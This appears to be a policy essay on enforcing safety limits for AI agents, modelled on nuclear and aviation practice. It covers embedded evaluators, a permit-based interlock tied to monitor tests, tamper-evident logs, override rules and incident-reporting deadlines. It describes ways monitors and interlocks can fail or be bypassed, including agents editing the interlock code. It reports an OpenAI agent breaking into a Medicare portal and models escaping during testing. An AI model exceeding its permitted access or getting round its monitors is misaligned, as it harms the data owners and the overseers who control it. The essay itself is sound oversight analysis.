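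### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators based at the company could notice a broken limit much sooner. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning fits the 2026 incidents.

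Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

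Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on those fees, but it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's products to do well. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

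OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A company could reduce that fear by stating in writing which information any employee may give an evaluator without asking permission.

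No evaluator can order a company to stop, but a company could promise not to loosen its table without the evaluator's written agreement and let the evaluator publish any refusal. The company could still break the promise, but it could not do so quietly. This arrangement would give the evaluator part of the FAA inspector's role without a new law.

### An interlock for the monitor

An inspector, even a resident one, usually learns of a violation after it has happened. An interlock is a device that prevents violations, such as the switch that stops a microwave from running with its door open. Reactors have automatic protective settings for the same reason, and the rule on reactivity margin at Chernobyl failed partly because no automatic setting enforced it.

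For the monitor in the sample specification, an interlock could work like this:

1. A test program sends the monitor an obviously forbidden action every 10 minutes.
2. If the monitor blocks it, the program issues a signed permit that expires after 12 minutes.
3. The server that runs the model looks for a valid permit each time an agent requests output.
4. If the permit has expired, the server switches the agents to restricted mode and starts the four-hour limit.
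5. If four hours pass without a new permit, the server refuses every request.

The agents need a fresh permit to continue at full speed, so a crashed test program or a broken network link has the same effect as a broken monitor. The server receives only requests to the model, so the systems that carry out the agents' commands need a similar check to block irreversible commands.

The permit's lifetime is a compromise between limiting unmonitored operation and avoiding needless restrictions. A 12-minute permit would let agents run unmonitored at full volume for at most 12 minutes, which uses about 8% of the risk budget in the earlier example. But if one test in 1,000 failed for no good reason, then at 144 tests a day the agents would drop into restricted mode needlessly about once a week, and engineers would soon ask for a way round the interlock. With a 22-minute permit, the agents would be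 restricted only after two failed tests in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 19 years if the false failures were independent. However, a real failure could then use about 15% of the budget. If harmful attempts were 100 times as common as assumed, a real failure could exceed the budget many times over with either permit, and the company would need to test about once a minute.

The agents in this example edit the company's code, which might include the interlock. The company should therefore keep the key that signs permits, and the software that checks permits, on systems the agents cannot reach. The interlock also cannot check everything in the table. It can confirm that reviewers are on duty, but it can check whether they read what they approve only by counting the planted requests they miss.

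### Logs and tests that outsiders can trust

An evaluator who arrives after an outage depends on the company's records, which the company could alter. A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. If the company sends the latest hash to the evaluator every hour, it cannot rewrite anything more than an hour old without causing a mismatch with the hashes the evaluator holds. The hash does not reveal what the entries contain, so sending it does not expose customer data.

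This proves only that nobody has changed the log, not that it was complete or true when it was written. The paperwork at Three Mile Island recorded a successful test two days before the accident. Comparing the log with a second count would help find omissions. If the server produced 200,000 responses that called for an action and the log holds 180,000 actions, somebody has to explain the difference.

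A small team with a complete log can detect frequent violations by checking a random sample. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that much of their work would be "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Suppose a company had 1,000 safeguard outages in a year and mishandled 50. An evaluator who examined 50 outages chosen at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one that was mishandled. If the company had mishandled only five, the chance would fall to about 23%. Krell's criticism is therefore right about rare violations, which may be the most serious.

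The same evaluators could run some of the scheduled tests. A company that writes both the monitor and its 200 test actions may gradually tune one to the other. If the evaluator supplies 50 of the actions each week without disclosing them beforehand, a monitor that does well only on familiar cases will score lower on those 50 than on the company's own.

### Who holds the override

Every interlock needs an override, because sometimes the interlock itself is faulty. The person who controls the override should not be the one who needs the work finished. One workable rule would let any single engineer stop the agents but require two people to restart them early, one of them from outside the team whose work has stopped. The override would name the jobs it covers, expire after four hours, and be recorded in the log.

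The company could borrow the rest from aviation and nuclear practice. It would tell its evaluator about each override within 24 hours, as an airline tells the FAA about an extension it has granted itself. A second override would need the evaluator's agreement. If the agents were fending off a cyberattack, stopping them might do more harm than leaving them on. For that case, the company could adopt the nuclear emergency rule, which lets a senior person depart from the limits immediately but requires them to report it within an hour.

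### Eighty-three days

Enforcement also depends on how quickly a company reports what went wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents released to the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

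| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

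The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

A US reactor licensee has one to eight hours to telephone the NRC about events that need an immediate report, and 60 days to send a written one. An eight-hour limit would have expired by 13 August for OpenAI. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025) gives a developer five days after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have meant 17 August, but OpenAI took at least 29 days.

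The comparison is slightly unfair, because a reactor licensee calls a regulator it deals with every week, whereas OpenAI had no such relationship with Services Australia. This may explain why OpenAI used a public inbox, but it doesn't explain the four-week delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nuclear rules deal with this by separating the short call from the full report. The EU code similarly calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Kwon accepted that it is better to tell people early with partial information. OpenAI now says it notifies affected parties immediately and supports mandatory reporting,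 as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. Australia is considering such a requirement.

None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days, because each starts when the company learns of the event. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. By October, that review was costing more than $500,000 a day and had led the company to notify over 100 organisations. Reviewing logs soon after each run would shorten this period, just as testing a reactor's pumps more often shortens the time a failure goes undetected.

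Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. A regulator that relies on such reports has to be careful with penalties, because heavy fines for promptly reported breaches would encourage companies to stay silent about breaches nobody else could find. It could reserve large fines for late reports and concealment.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In this comparison, that counts as a degraded configuration, which OpenAI had chosen deliberately. A table like the sample one would have required a compensating measure, such as replacing live connections with stored copies of websites. The EU code would require a report of that configuration only if a serious incident followed, and its reports include near misses only as patterns connected to such an incident. A reactor licensee must report any operation its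 specifications prohibit, even if no harm results, and an AI rule could likewise require a report for every expired time limit.

### Models outside the developer's control

An interlock works only if somebody controls the server. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the safeguards. The EU does not exempt these models from its strictest duties if they pose systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but those duties fall on the developer, who cannot recall a downloaded copy. So the developer has to decide before release whether the model would be acceptable with every external safeguard permanently missing. EASA applies a similar test when it requires no calculated time limit for an item because flying with it broken already meets the safety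 objective.

The aviation approach is easier to apply to businesses that host a model themselves, because it already separates the manufacturer from the operator. The developer could publish a master list of the safeguards its safety case relies on, and each business could write its own stricter version. A hospital with a contract or insurance policy would have a reason to follow its list, but a hobbyist running a downloaded copy would not. No regulator keeps a register of people who run models, as the FAA does for aircraft.

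Responsibility also splits when a customer uses a model on the developer's servers. The developer can test its own monitor but not the customer's network filter. The customer's test program could send its own permit to the developer's server, which would run the agent at full speed only if both that permit and the developer's were valid.

### Several regulators and hurried competitors

If Europe allowed four hours without a monitor and New York allowed 24, a company whose agents share servers would have to apply the shorter limit everywhere or keep its European work separate. The disagreement over the French ramp checks shows how long such differences can last, even between regulators that cooperate closely. The EU is seeking common AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk, but President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws against American companies.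 Regulators could agree on a format for reports and tests more easily than on limits, and companies could then give every regulator the same records.

Competition also makes the limits harder to enforce. If a rival is about to release a model, the team whose agents have stopped will ask for an extension, and the team that refuses it will be blamed for the delay. A shared minimum would help, as the FAA's master lists did for airlines. It would also help if AI companies published how often they extended each limit, which they could do without describing the work involved. The NRC already lists its notices of enforcement discretion by plant and date, so anyone can see which licensees ask for relief. A company with 40 extensions in a quarter would have to explain them to customers and insurers, although a company with none might have set generous limits.

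### Whether fixed rules would be out of date on arrival

A common objection is that AI changes too fast for written rules. The AI Act is good evidence for this, because its first serious enforcement test concerns models that escaped during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Nuclear regulation can also be slow to change. Two Florida reactors adopted the NRC's modern specifications 28 years after the rule that defined them.

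However, the event that triggers the AI Act's duties, placing a model on the market, quickly became outdated. A specification whose limits apply whenever a model runs would avoid that problem. Its entry for the monitor would also stay current if the monitor were replaced, because the sample table defines each safeguard by its tests.

The numbers will still go out of date, so they should not be in a statute. A law could require companies to have a specification, stop when they are outside it and report when they exceed it. The limits themselves could be in a separate document that the company and its evaluator revise every few weeks. The NRC did something similar when it let plants move certain core limits into a separate report. Both approaches have the same drawback, which is that the company gains control over the document. Critics of the NRC's 1995 rule disliked this too.

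A stale entry is more dangerous than a missing one because staff will trust it. Giving each entry an expiry date would make neglect inconvenient rather than dangerous. If nobody renewed the monitor's entry within, say, 90 days, the four-hour allowance would lapse, and the agents would have to stop as soon as the monitor failed.
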